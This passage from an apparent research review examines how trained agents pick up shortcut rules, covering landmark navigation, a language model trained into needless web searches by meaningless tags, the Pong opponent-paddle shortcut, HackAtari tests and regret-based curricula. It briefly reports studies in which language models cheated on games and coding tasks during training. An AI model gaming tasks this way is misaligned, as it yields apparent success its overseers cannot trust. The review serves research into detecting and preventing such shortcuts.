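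An agent heading for the platform can often keep the east poster in view, so comparing the east and north posters doesn't separate how often an agent sees a poster from how easy the poster is to use. A more useful comparison keeps the poster on the north wall and changes the training. Liu and Borisyuk gave some agents an extra task at every step, such as predicting which wall they were facing or which quarter of the arena they were in, and used the correct answers to train the network. Agents given tasks like these learned more slowly at first, but they almost stopped circling and ended up with better policies. Most tasks that involved predicting an exact number, such as the distance to the platform, had no clear effect.

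Collecting more experience before each update also helped, though this change had nothing to do with landmarks. Agents that updated their networks every 1,600 steps generally didn't reach the best policy, while those that collected at least 3,200 steps before each update did. Rewards are rare in this task, so a small batch may contain little for the agent to learn from. The presence of the poster in the arena clearly didn't determine how well an agent navigated. But these results don't isolate the effect of using a landmark, because the agents may have looked at the poster more or less often depending on their training, and the additional tasks gave the network information about location and direction that the reward did not.

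As in the later arena, the networks' codes for location and direction settled early, after about 1 million of the 3 million training steps, while behaviour kept improving. Agents with a stronger code for direction were more likely to go straight to the platform. The strength of the location code was less closely linked to taking a direct route, perhaps because the platform was always in the south-east.

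Mice and people also move from aimless searching to more direct routes as they practise, but they circle less than these agents did. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that motivation may explain the difference. A mouse may want to get out of the water, whereas the agent gains only a slightly higher discounted reward by taking a direct path.

### When landmarks help people

In experiments with people, researchers can add or remove landmarks without changing the route. In *The role of distal landmarks and individual differences in acquiring spatial representations*, Buckley, Austen and McGregor (2024) taught people a roundabout route past 15 objects in a virtual garden maze. Half the participants could see large, distant landmarks above the walls from everywhere in the maze. All participants practised until they could walk the whole route without a mistake. They then had to point towards objects hidden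 behind the walls and find their way from one object to another. In some of the wayfinding trials, the learned route passed five junctions and the shortcut only three.

The landmarks had no detectable effect on pointing or shortcut-taking, either in the 80 people who learned a simple route or in the 80 who learned one with more turns. These people could probably keep track of their own turns and distances well enough without landmarks. The group with the more complicated route pointed less accurately and took fewer shortcuts, which goes against the idea that a more challenging environment builds better spatial knowledge, at least over a session of about an hour. However, the groups differed in more than the route, since the first were adults recruited online and the second were younger university students.

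In another experiment, Buckley and colleagues taught 120 people the two halves of the simple route separately, so that nobody walked directly from one half to the other. This time, people with landmarks pointed more accurately between the halves than people without them. A third group learned with landmarks but took the tests without them and lost the advantage, which suggests that they had been relying on the landmarks. Landmarks probably helped when they supplied information that people couldn't get by tracking their own movements, in this case how the two halves fitted together.

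In both experiments, individuals who pointed more accurately tended to take more or better shortcut routes. But although the landmarks improved the group's pointing, they did not make people better at taking shortcut routes between the halves. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a landmark score in a network as a measure of what the agent can do.

### People and networks on the same task

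*Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025) compared people with networks directly. Each trial used a new 8-by-8 grid, so no fixed route could become a habit. Every free square held a picture of an object. Participants first saw where some of the objects were, which became landmarks, and then where the goal was. They then had to reach the goal from an unfamiliar square, seeing only their current square and its neighbours. At each step, they chose either a direction or a neighbouring object.

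The networks, which had a memory and were trained with PPO on an equivalent task, developed almost the same strategy as people. They chose a direction in 73.2% of moves, compared with 73.8% for people in grids without obstacles. Both usually chose directions to head towards the goal, and switched to choosing objects when next to a landmark or the goal.

One experiment with 100 people varied the number of landmarks but kept the total at 16 views, from two landmarks seen eight times each to 16 landmarks seen once each. The number of landmarks had no effect on how many steps people needed. With fewer landmarks, people benefited more from coming across one, but they tended to come across one later. Repeated viewing therefore seems to have made each landmark more useful, in a task where people knew that they would need it. People also did better when they could choose which squares to look at,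 and they tended to choose squares that were central and well spread out.

The networks' performance didn't depend on the number of landmarks either. But Lan and colleagues had given the networks noisy estimates of where the landmarks were, to imitate the limits of human memory. The networks never had to learn a landmark's position by seeing it repeatedly, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of seeing a landmark often.

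Unlike the arena with the pink wall, the networks provide a test of whether the agent's behaviour depends on landmark information. In each network, Lan and colleagues found the ten units whose activity best predicted choosing an object and the ten that best predicted choosing a direction. The object units carried more information about whether a landmark was next to the agent. When the experimenters switched off the object units, the networks chose objects less often and needed more steps when only objects were allowed. Switching off the direction units made the networks choose objects more often and did more harm when only directions were allowed.

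All these networks trained on the same kinds of grid and developed similar strategies. Lan and colleagues propose training networks in different environments to test whether this could explain why people navigate differently. The experiment would repeat the comparison between Padua and Salt Lake City with agents for which landmarks are useful in every episode.

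## Do harder tasks, longer training or greater skill reduce reliance on cues?

The agents in the arena with the pink wall kept improving for millions of steps after they had learned to reach the target. One might expect this further training to eventually replace a crude rule with a better one, because a rule that works only some of the time leaves reward uncollected.

Greater skill and longer training could also increase reliance on cues. A cue can only trigger a skill that the agent has, so a skilled agent may have more abilities to misuse than a beginner. Suau and colleagues argue that an agent is unlikely to pick up false correlations until it settles on one way of doing the task, which usually happens late in training.

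### A tag that sets off a web search

The most direct support for a link between skill and shortcuts comes from an experiment on a language model. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with access to a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python helps. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whichever tools it used.

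In each training run, all the questions of one kind had a tag and the other kind had none. Three tags, used on the factual questions, suggested searching: a made-up label naming a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to mark the final answer in a format common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others, used on the mathematics problems, suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell. None of the tags carried any information about whether a question needed a tool.

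The experimenters then tested each agent on the same questions with and without the tag. For a tool T that a question x does not require, and a tag a, they calculated

Δ = P(T | x, a) − P(T | x),

which is the rate at which the agent used the tool with the tag present, minus the rate without it. Checking the answers would not be enough, because an agent can search the web, ignore what it finds and still solve the problem.

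The table shows how often agents trained with tagged factual questions searched the web when given mathematics problems. The agents had trained on problems from the DeepMath collection but not on those from GSM8K, another problem set.

| Tag | DeepMath, without → with tag | Δ (points) | GSM8K, without → with tag | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | +19.9 | 0.9% → 40.1% | +39.2 |
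| "Reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | +7.7 | 1.2% → 21.3% | +20.1 |
| Answer format | 1.7% → 23.4% | +21.7 | 0.0% → 9.5% | +9.5 |

Δ was never above 0.4 points for the untrained model or above 1.8 points for agents trained without a tag, so the model learned the habit from the tagged questions. In the most extreme case, the tag raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so checking only the answers would have missed nearly all of the effect.

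The programming tags had no comparable effect on Python use. The notebook header lowered it by 0.3 points on factual questions. A line that usually opens a Python script produced the largest rise, 5.2 points, but the same line raised Python use by 4.1 points in an agent trained without any tag.

### Greater skill, or just more learning?

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics questions. They conclude that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool reliably.

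The evidence for this is limited. It comes from two tools, each with its own kind of question and tags, and one training run per condition. "Competence" also combines how good the agent is with how much it has just improved. On the test questions, the untrained model solved 58.2% of the DeepMath problems and answered 25.4% of the factual questions correctly. After training without a tag, it scored 56.4% and 55.2%, respectively. The agent therefore finished about equally accurate on both, but it gained much of its factual accuracy during training, whereas it already had its mathematical accuracy beforehand.

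A simpler reading is that the agent learns to associate a tag with whatever behaviour training is strengthening at the time. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt each question eight times and compares each reward with the average of the eight. In an invented example, the agent searches in four of its attempts at a tagged factual question and gets three right, but gets only one right in the four attempts without a search. The average reward is 0.5. The attempts with a search therefore score +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, for a total of +1, and the update makes searching more likely when the tag is present.

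If Python makes no difference to the success rate on a mathematics problem, the same sum is 0, and the agent forms no new habit that could become linked to a tag. The sum is also 0 if all eight attempts succeed. On this account, an agent that had already mastered Python would be no more likely to form the shortcut than one that could not use it.

Learning the skill was also not enough to make the agent rely on the tag. When Yang and colleagues put the programming tags on the factual questions instead, the agent still learned to search, and the tags again appeared on the questions that required searching. But they raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Search tags on mathematics problems raised Python use by at most 2.2 points. The meaning of a tag therefore seems to matter, which fits the view that networks learn some features more readily than others. However, a programming tag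 may also have suggested Python and so worked against the link with searching. A meaningless string would have been a useful comparison, because every tag suggested one tool or the other.

To separate skill from learning, an experiment could keep the tool, the tag and the type of question fixed. It could use two groups of mathematics problems, one where Python raises the model's success rate from 10% to 40% and one where it raises the rate from 50% to 80%, so that the tool's benefit is the same at two levels of difficulty. Some agents would also practise with Python before the tag appeared. These agents should form the shortcut more readily if skill makes an agent vulnerable, but less readily if learning while the tag is present matters, because they have less left to learn.

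### Weaker correlations and a price for needless calls

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format tag indicated that a question called for a search. Δ on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the tagged training questions called for a search, 11.7 when 80% did, and 0.0 when 70% did. Δ on GSM8K showed the same drop, from 8.4 to 0.0. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting was run only once.

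In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels had a large effect, whereas here a tag that was wrong 20% of the time still caused many needless searches. This may be because an agent that missed the coin lost the whole reward, while an agent that searched needlessly lost nothing unless the search led to a wrong answer.

The remedy that Yang and colleagues tested adds such a cost. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, looked at the question, the tool and what the agent had typed into it. It counted a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. The reward became

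R = r − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer after one needless search was therefore worth 0.5, and after two it was worth nothing.

With this penalty, Δ fell to 0.3 points or less for all three search tags. Accuracy on GSM8K problems tagged with the web-index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. But the agents made almost no searches on mathematics problems, with or without a tag. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only for mathematics, and an agent that never searched would have passed the same test, so it would help to know how often these agents still searched when a factual question required it.

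### When longer training helps

More training can weaken a shortcut in classifiers. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on lists of +1s and −1s. In one version, the correct label was the product of ten particular entries, which is hard to learn. The product of four other entries was easier to learn and matched the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The networks learned this easier cue first, but it kept giving the wrong label on the remaining examples. With unlimited fresh data, they eventually learned the correct rule even when λ was 0.99.

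The cue slowed them down, however. Once a network makes the best possible use of the cue, the push towards the correct rule shrinks to

4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would be without the correlation. That is 0.96 when λ is 0.6, 0.36 when λ is 0.9, and 0.04 when λ is 0.99. At λ = 1 it is zero, and further training does not help. This last case corresponds to the mazes in which the cheese never left its corner.

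Qiu and colleagues also found that a network can stop acting on a cue but still encode it. When λ was about 0.6, the cue became harder to read from the network's internal activity as the network learned the correct rule. At high values of λ, the cue remained readable even after long training.

The different time courses in the maze studies therefore need not contradict one another. PPO agents did worse on out-of-trajectory tests late in training, probably because they had stopped visiting the places where location was misleading. Liu and Borisyuk's agents used the open route more and more, in an arena where the gap kept opening and closing at random. Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, and the agents kept preferences from the first, which lost them little reward while they learned the second. The time course seems to depend on whether later training still includes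 cases in which following the cue loses reward.

Longer episodes helped Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agents for the same reason. Greater skill can also bring an agent into such cases, as it did for the tree-chopping agent.

### Harder examples can strengthen a cue

A network can also drop a cue that never fails in training. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These images made up 2% of the class, and no images in other classes had the line. After training, the researchers added the line to test images from a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the class trained with the line.

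The researchers had already measured each image's difficulty by another network's error early in training on the unaltered photographs. When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the network relied on it at first but later stopped, and by the end almost none of the test images misled it. When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network misclassified nearly all the test images that had it, and further training did not help. Between these extremes, reliance on the line increased more than proportionally with difficulty.

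Gradient starvation may explain this. In an easy image, the network soon becomes confident in the right answer from the object itself, so using the line barely reduces the error further. The line remains useful in a hard image. This evidence suggests that harder examples strengthen a shortcut, at least in classifiers. But Mulchandani and Kim varied the difficulty of a few examples within one task, which is different from making the whole task harder.

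Their experiment measured difficulty before adding the cue, which matters because the cue can distort the measurement. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that widely used scores for choosing training examples depend largely on misleading features, and so fail to capture how hard the relevant features are. In the cheese mazes, a score based on the agent's success would rate a maze as easy just because the cheese was in the corner.

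### What is missing in navigation

A brief literature search found no study that measured agents' reliance on a cue while varying the difficulty of a navigation task or using a curriculum of increasing difficulty. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed difficulty incidentally when they simplified the yellow-line maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. The agents still preferred yellow, but the objects had also become easier to see.

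Govoni and Romanczuk (2026), in *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, varied the quality of a cue instead. Their simulated agents had to find a hidden patch in a square arena with four distinguishable walls and up to five other agents. Some of these walked straight to the patch and the rest wandered at random. Govoni and Romanczuk then compared how long each trained agent took to reach the patch alone and with another agent already on it.

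The agents' typical dependence on others rose sharply when at least two of those others knew the way, but did not rise further when more did. Some agents hardly moved when they were alone. Others used the walls for most of the journey but relied on another agent to find the patch at the end, so being able to navigate did not end their reliance on the cue. These networks learned through an evolutionary algorithm, and reinforcement learning might give different results.

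Studies of language models that exploit loopholes in their tasks also vary difficulty, though this behaviour is closer to reward hacking than to following a misleading cue. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models mostly cheated more as games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses or the Tower of Hanoi had more disks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began to cheat during reinforcement learning at about the time their genuine success levelled off or fell. Yet they cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, possibly because cheating was also harder there, as the paper suggests. Experiments on difficulty therefore need to measure the difficulty of the shortcut as well as that of the task.

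The mazes in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would suit such an experiment. They start as empty rooms of 15 by 15 squares, and each edit adds one to five blocks, up to a total of 60. Experimenters could put the cheese in the corner in 95% of mazes and in a random position in the rest, then train some agents with few blocks, some with many, and some with a number that rises during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues already use edits that add or remove walls without moving the cheese. The experimenters would have to discard any maze whose walls cut the mouse off from the cheese.

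Every agent would take the same tests, in pairs of mazes that differ only in where the cheese is. Comparing agents after the same number of training steps would show the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at equal success rates would help separate that effect from skill. Extra walls can also increase the reward an agent loses by going to the wrong corner first, which by itself should discourage the shortcut, so the training mazes should be matched for that loss. If agents in the crowded mazes still relied more on the corner, the result would resemble the one for classifiers, where harder examples increased reliance on the cue.

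## How can a test show that an agent uses a shortcut rule?

A clean test would use pairs of mazes that differ only in where the cheese is. Most tests of trained agents are less controlled. Experimenters change something about a game, run the agent without further training and find that its score drops. The drop alone doesn't show that the agent relied on a cue that the change made useless, because the new version may also be harder, or the picture may contain something unfamiliar that the network processes poorly.

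### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle, and a simple program moves the left paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the left paddle. An agent can therefore tell how high the ball is by looking at the left paddle.

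Delfosse and colleagues discovered that agents use a shortcut in *Pong* while studying SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small network trained with PPO then chooses an action. The experimenters copy the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In *Pong*, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

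To test this, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. But SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects played well whether or not it was visible, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to play well. The pixel-based agents could still have failed because they had never been trained on images with the opponent's paddle missing.

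A second modified version, called "lazy enemy", avoids most of this problem. The opponent stays visible, but after returning the ball it doesn't move until the agent has hit the ball back. All the objects look the same as before, and the opponent should be easier to beat. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO agents' score fell from 18 to −15 on this version, where −21 means losing every point.

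Other agents trained only on ordinary *Pong* did much better against the lazy opponent. PPO agents that saw the objects with the background masked out scored 18 in the original game and 12 against the lazy opponent. Their scores show that an agent can handle this change without retraining. The masking may not explain their success, because they also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

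### Why maps of important pixels missed the problem

An importance map highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. In *Pong*, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were playing as intended.

The importance maps could accurately show which objects the agent uses and still give the wrong impression, because they don't show how it uses them. Suppose an agent follows the rule "when the ball is coming towards me, move level with the opponent's paddle". It needs the ball to know when to move, the opponent's paddle to know where to go, and its own paddle to know which way to move. All three objects matter, but the rule fails once the opponent stops following the ball.

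Langosco and colleagues found a similar limit with maps of their CoinRun critic. The maps suggested that the end wall mattered more than the coin, but the coin might still have mattered somewhat. It was also hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the critic's estimate, and dangerous buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise it.

The decision tree was more informative because it showed which relation between the objects determined the action. But giving an agent a list of objects doesn't stop it from learning the shortcut rule, since the list still contains two heights that almost always match. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents a model of what causes what. In *Pong*, the ball's position determines how the opponent moves. Holding the opponent still does not change the path of a ball already on its way to the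 agent, so an agent with the right causal model would know to follow the ball.

Their tool, COMET, is designed to extract such a model from the memory where the game stores its current state. It uses a recording of about 8,000 steps of human play and searches for simple equations that predict how the stored values change. It correctly identified the values for the ball's speed. But observation alone again favoured a false rule, that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. This is almost always true and is simpler than the real rule. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the opponent's movement rule changes with it. They didn't train agents on the extracted models, so we don't know whether this approach would prevent shortcut rules.

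### Easier versions of Atari games

To find out how common such failures are, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 modifications to Atari games. Most of them make a game easier for people or leave it about as hard, because an agent that fails at a harder game may just lack the skill. Lack of skill is a less plausible explanation when the game has become easier.

The experimenters tested agents on 17 games with a total of 32 modifications. The pixel-based agents used PPO, IMPALA (a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once), or one of four methods from the DQN family. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the original game. The experimenters then ran 30 episodes of each version, spread over three random seeds, without further training.

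They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one modified version of each. Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained in the analysis, an average of eight or nine per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes.

For both people and agents, Blüml and colleagues measured the change in performance as

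((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|,

where M and M′ are the player's scores in the original and modified games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. For the PPO agents in *Pong*, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, so the result is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, a drop of about 85%.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the modification replaces two banks with police cars, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based methods generally did worse. The table gives some of the scores before and after the modification.

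| Game and modification | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play, modified game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 | 1 |
| *Pong*: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| *Freeway*: cars don't move | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| *Frostbite*: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
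| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |

Even so, IMPALA's average across the modified games stayed above the level of expert human players, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an expert's score in the original game. IMPALA did far better than experts in some games, scoring about 18 times the expert level in a modified version of *Star Gunner*. But it scored zero in the modified versions of *Bank Heist*, *Frostbite*, *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. The average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so it doesn't reflect how badly an agent does in its worst games.

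SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at about 20%. Their drop was less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but they and the other object-based agents still did much worse after many of the gameplay changes.

### Did people have an unfair advantage?

The main objection to this comparison is that people could learn while playing the modified game, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Each person's score came from the middle half of their results over the 15 minutes, so it could include games played after they had adapted. Everyone also played the modified version last, when they had practised most, and no comparison group kept playing the original. The sample instructions for *Freeway* also told players that the cars had stopped. Scoring only each person's first modified game would be fairer.

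People also played some games too badly for their scores to be good evidence of difficulty. In *Boxing*, they did slightly worse than random play in both versions, yet the formula counts this as an improvement of about half. After the colour change, the PPO agents scored −1, about the same as people. In *Pong*, people lost heavily to both opponents. The evidence that the modified game was easier for people is much stronger in *Freeway*, *Frostbite* and *Kangaroo*, where their scores at least doubled.

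A better answer to the objection is that some agents coped with a change even though their weights were also fixed. In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the cars were stopped, IMPALA scored 35, compared with 33 in the original game, while all four methods in the DQN family scored less than 1. Fixed weights therefore don't explain why the DQN agents failed.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared two sets of agents on 13 games. Both sets had the same network design and were given the positions of the objects. Agents given positions on the screen lost 30% of their score on HackAtari modifications of the games, while agents given positions relative to a key object, usually the player's character, lost only 4%. The agents given screen positions had to learn the same response separately for different parts of the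 screen, which may explain much of their larger drop.

The results support the second part of the objection, that some modifications change only the picture. When the player's boxer turned red, all six pixel-based methods fell from scores between 77 and 99 to slightly below zero, while none of the six types of object-based agent lost more than 14 points. The pixel-based agents could no longer interpret the picture, although the game was no harder. The PPO agents also saw the game in shades of grey, so a change that was obvious to a person could have made the boxer harder for them to see.

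One could call recognising the boxer by its colour a shortcut rule, but the drop in performance doesn't show that the agent had misunderstood how to box. Averaging such results with those from *Pong* mixes failures of perception with failures to choose the right action.

Even modifications that leave the objects' appearance unchanged can be hard to interpret. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, because this earned more reward. Removing the monkeys takes away these agents' main source of points, and they score zero. They may never have learned to climb. If so, the score shows a missing skill, and the original problem was that the reward favoured punching.

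Two modifications to *Freeway* both stopped the cars but had opposite results. With the modification in the table, PPO did badly and IMPALA did well. With another, labelled "stop all cars edge", PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. An agent that waits for the car in front to pass would get stuck behind a parked car but could cross freely if the cars had stopped out of its way. This might explain some of the results, but checking it would require watching what the agents did.

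### Pursuing the wrong goal or just lost?

Langosco and colleagues' formal test distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that fails to pursue any goal competently. It compares how probable the agent's path is under a goal-seeking policy and under a "device", a policy that optimises nothing.

They tried the calculation on paths they had generated themselves in a 20-by-20 grid, not on paths from trained networks. Some paths led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Others imitated a policy that had memorised one route. These started at a random square, wandered until they crossed the route, and then followed it.

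The candidate goals were all the reachable squares. For each one, the calculation modelled an agent that heads for that square but makes some share of its moves at random, and averaged over all possible shares. The candidate devices could choose a move based only on the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal). Such a device can't tell one empty square from another, so it is unlikely to take the shortest path to an unmarked square.

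The negative logarithm of a path's probability is lower when the path is more probable. For the paths to the old goal, it averaged 14.1 assuming the walker was pursuing a goal and 30 assuming it was a device. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, this gap of 15.9, taken at face value, makes the goal explanation about e^15.9, or 8 million, times more probable. For the memorised route, the values were 72 for the goal explanation and 69 for the device explanation, which favours the device.

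The test's result depends heavily on which goals and devices the experimenters include. In *Pong*, moving level with the opponent's paddle could count as a goal, but a device could also have the rule "move towards the height of the opponent's paddle", and both would predict the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful starting probabilities for the possible goals are generally hard to choose, and that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into the framework.

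The test also doesn't identify the cue an agent uses. An agent that steers by wall colour, as in the earlier example, would probably count as a device in repainted mazes, although it follows a shortcut rule. Showing that an agent was pursuing some goal also wouldn't show which feature of the scene it used to navigate.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test starts by separating the cue from the goal while changing as little else as possible. Moving the coin in CoinRun does this well, because the agent's route shows whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Removing the monkeys from *Kangaroo* changes too much, because it takes away both a danger and a source of reward.

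HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in its editable memory, so many of its modifications just switch something off. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games in *JAXtari* so that experimenters can edit the rules directly, for example by moving the ladders in *Kangaroo* or turning a bonus into a penalty. PPO agents again mostly performed worse on modified versions of 15 rebuilt games. *JAXtari* recommends reporting the original score, the modified score and the change between them, but these figures don't show which cue an agent used.

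The test also needs a control for difficulty. One option is an agent that never had access to the cue, like the SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects. If it does well in both versions, a player doesn't need the cue. Experimenters can also train new agents on the modified game to find out what score is achievable. People can serve as a control too, if they play the original clearly better than chance and the experimenters score their first attempts separately.

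Finally, experimenters need to measure which feature the agent followed. In *Pong*, they could take recorded pictures in which the ball is approaching the agent and make two edited copies of each. They would move only the opponent's paddle in one copy, and only the ball, by the same distance, in the other. This would be a counterfactual test, like comparing a language model's answers to the same question with and without a tag.

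If the agent's probability of moving up depends on the height of the opponent's paddle but not on the height of the ball, the agent is following the paddle. An agent that is confused by the unusual combination of positions should not shift consistently towards either the paddle or the ball. The experimenters could also change a similar number of pixels in the scoreboard to see how much an irrelevant change affects the agent's choice.

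## Is random variety in training enough, or must counterexamples be sought?

Once a test has exposed a shortcut rule, the obvious remedy is to train the agent in levels where the rule fails. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a lot, but the experimenters already knew which object to move. A designer who doesn't know which cue the agent will rely on can either vary everything at random and hope that enough useful levels turn up, or search for levels in which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches, first in theory and then in three maze tasks.

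### How a high average can hide a proxy goal

The theory sorts levels into two kinds. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than some amount C. One such policy is enough because others may achieve the intended goal by chance, as when a mouse heading for the corner happens to walk over the cheese.

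Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share among the levels the agent meets later. Returns run from 0 to 1, and V(π, Λ) is the average return of policy π over a mixture of levels Λ. Ordinary training maximises this average only approximately, so suppose it ends with a policy within ε of the best.

The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in the later levels and satisfies both

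V(π, Λ_train) ≥ max V(·, Λ_train) − ε

and

V(π, Λ_later) < max V(·, Λ_later) − βC.

A policy that nearly maximises average reward in training can still pursue the wrong goal. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses no reward in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and earns nothing in those mazes, still averages a reward of 0.99. If training can only get within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop there. In later mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, this mouse could earn nothing.

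The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't predict that it will happen. It leaves out the network's tendency to learn some rules more easily than others, which has to be measured in experiments.

### A guarantee from worst-case regret

The alternative is to train the agent against an adversary, a program that picks the levels in which the agent has the most regret. In a single level θ, regret is

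G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ),

the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An adversary facing the mouse in the example would select only the 1% of mazes that the mouse gets wrong. The best return there is about 1 and the mouse earns 0, so a loss that lowered the average by 0.01 becomes a regret of 1.

The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Every such policy satisfies

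V(π, Λ_later) ≥ max V(·, Λ_later) − ε

for any mixture of later levels, provided that the adversary could have chosen those levels too. The proof is short. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero can't lose more than ε anywhere.

This nearly restates the definition of low regret everywhere. Although both theorems use the same ε, the second condition is much harder to meet, because getting within 0.01 of the best return is much harder in the worst level than on average. The second theorem is therefore a good reason to aim for low worst-case regret, but it doesn't show that training will achieve it. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

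It weakens further when the agent can't see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever the mouse does, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two versions of the maze. Once its regret is below 0.5 everywhere else, the objective doesn't reward further improvement, even in mazes where the cheese is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could address this.

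In tests on the cheese mazes, an adversary that looked for the levels with the lowest return mostly selected mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up about 80% of its selection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has a regret of zero, because no policy could do better, so maximising regret does not favour it.

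### Three ways to pick the next maze

*Domain randomisation* uses no adversary. Before each update, it generates a fresh batch of levels at random, and the agent plays them and trains on the results. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the special case in which a teacher that selects levels assigns them all the same value.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version of *prioritised level replay*, which keeps a store of levels in which the agent seems to do badly.

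1. It generates a batch of random levels and runs the agent in them without training it.
2. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the highest-scoring levels, up to 4,096 of them.
3. In about one cycle out of three, it instead draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them with PPO and updates their scores.

After each round of training, *ACCEL* also copies the levels the agent has just played, applies 12 small random edits to each copy and keeps the copies with high regret. An edit might add a wall or move the mouse's starting place. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level it had already found.

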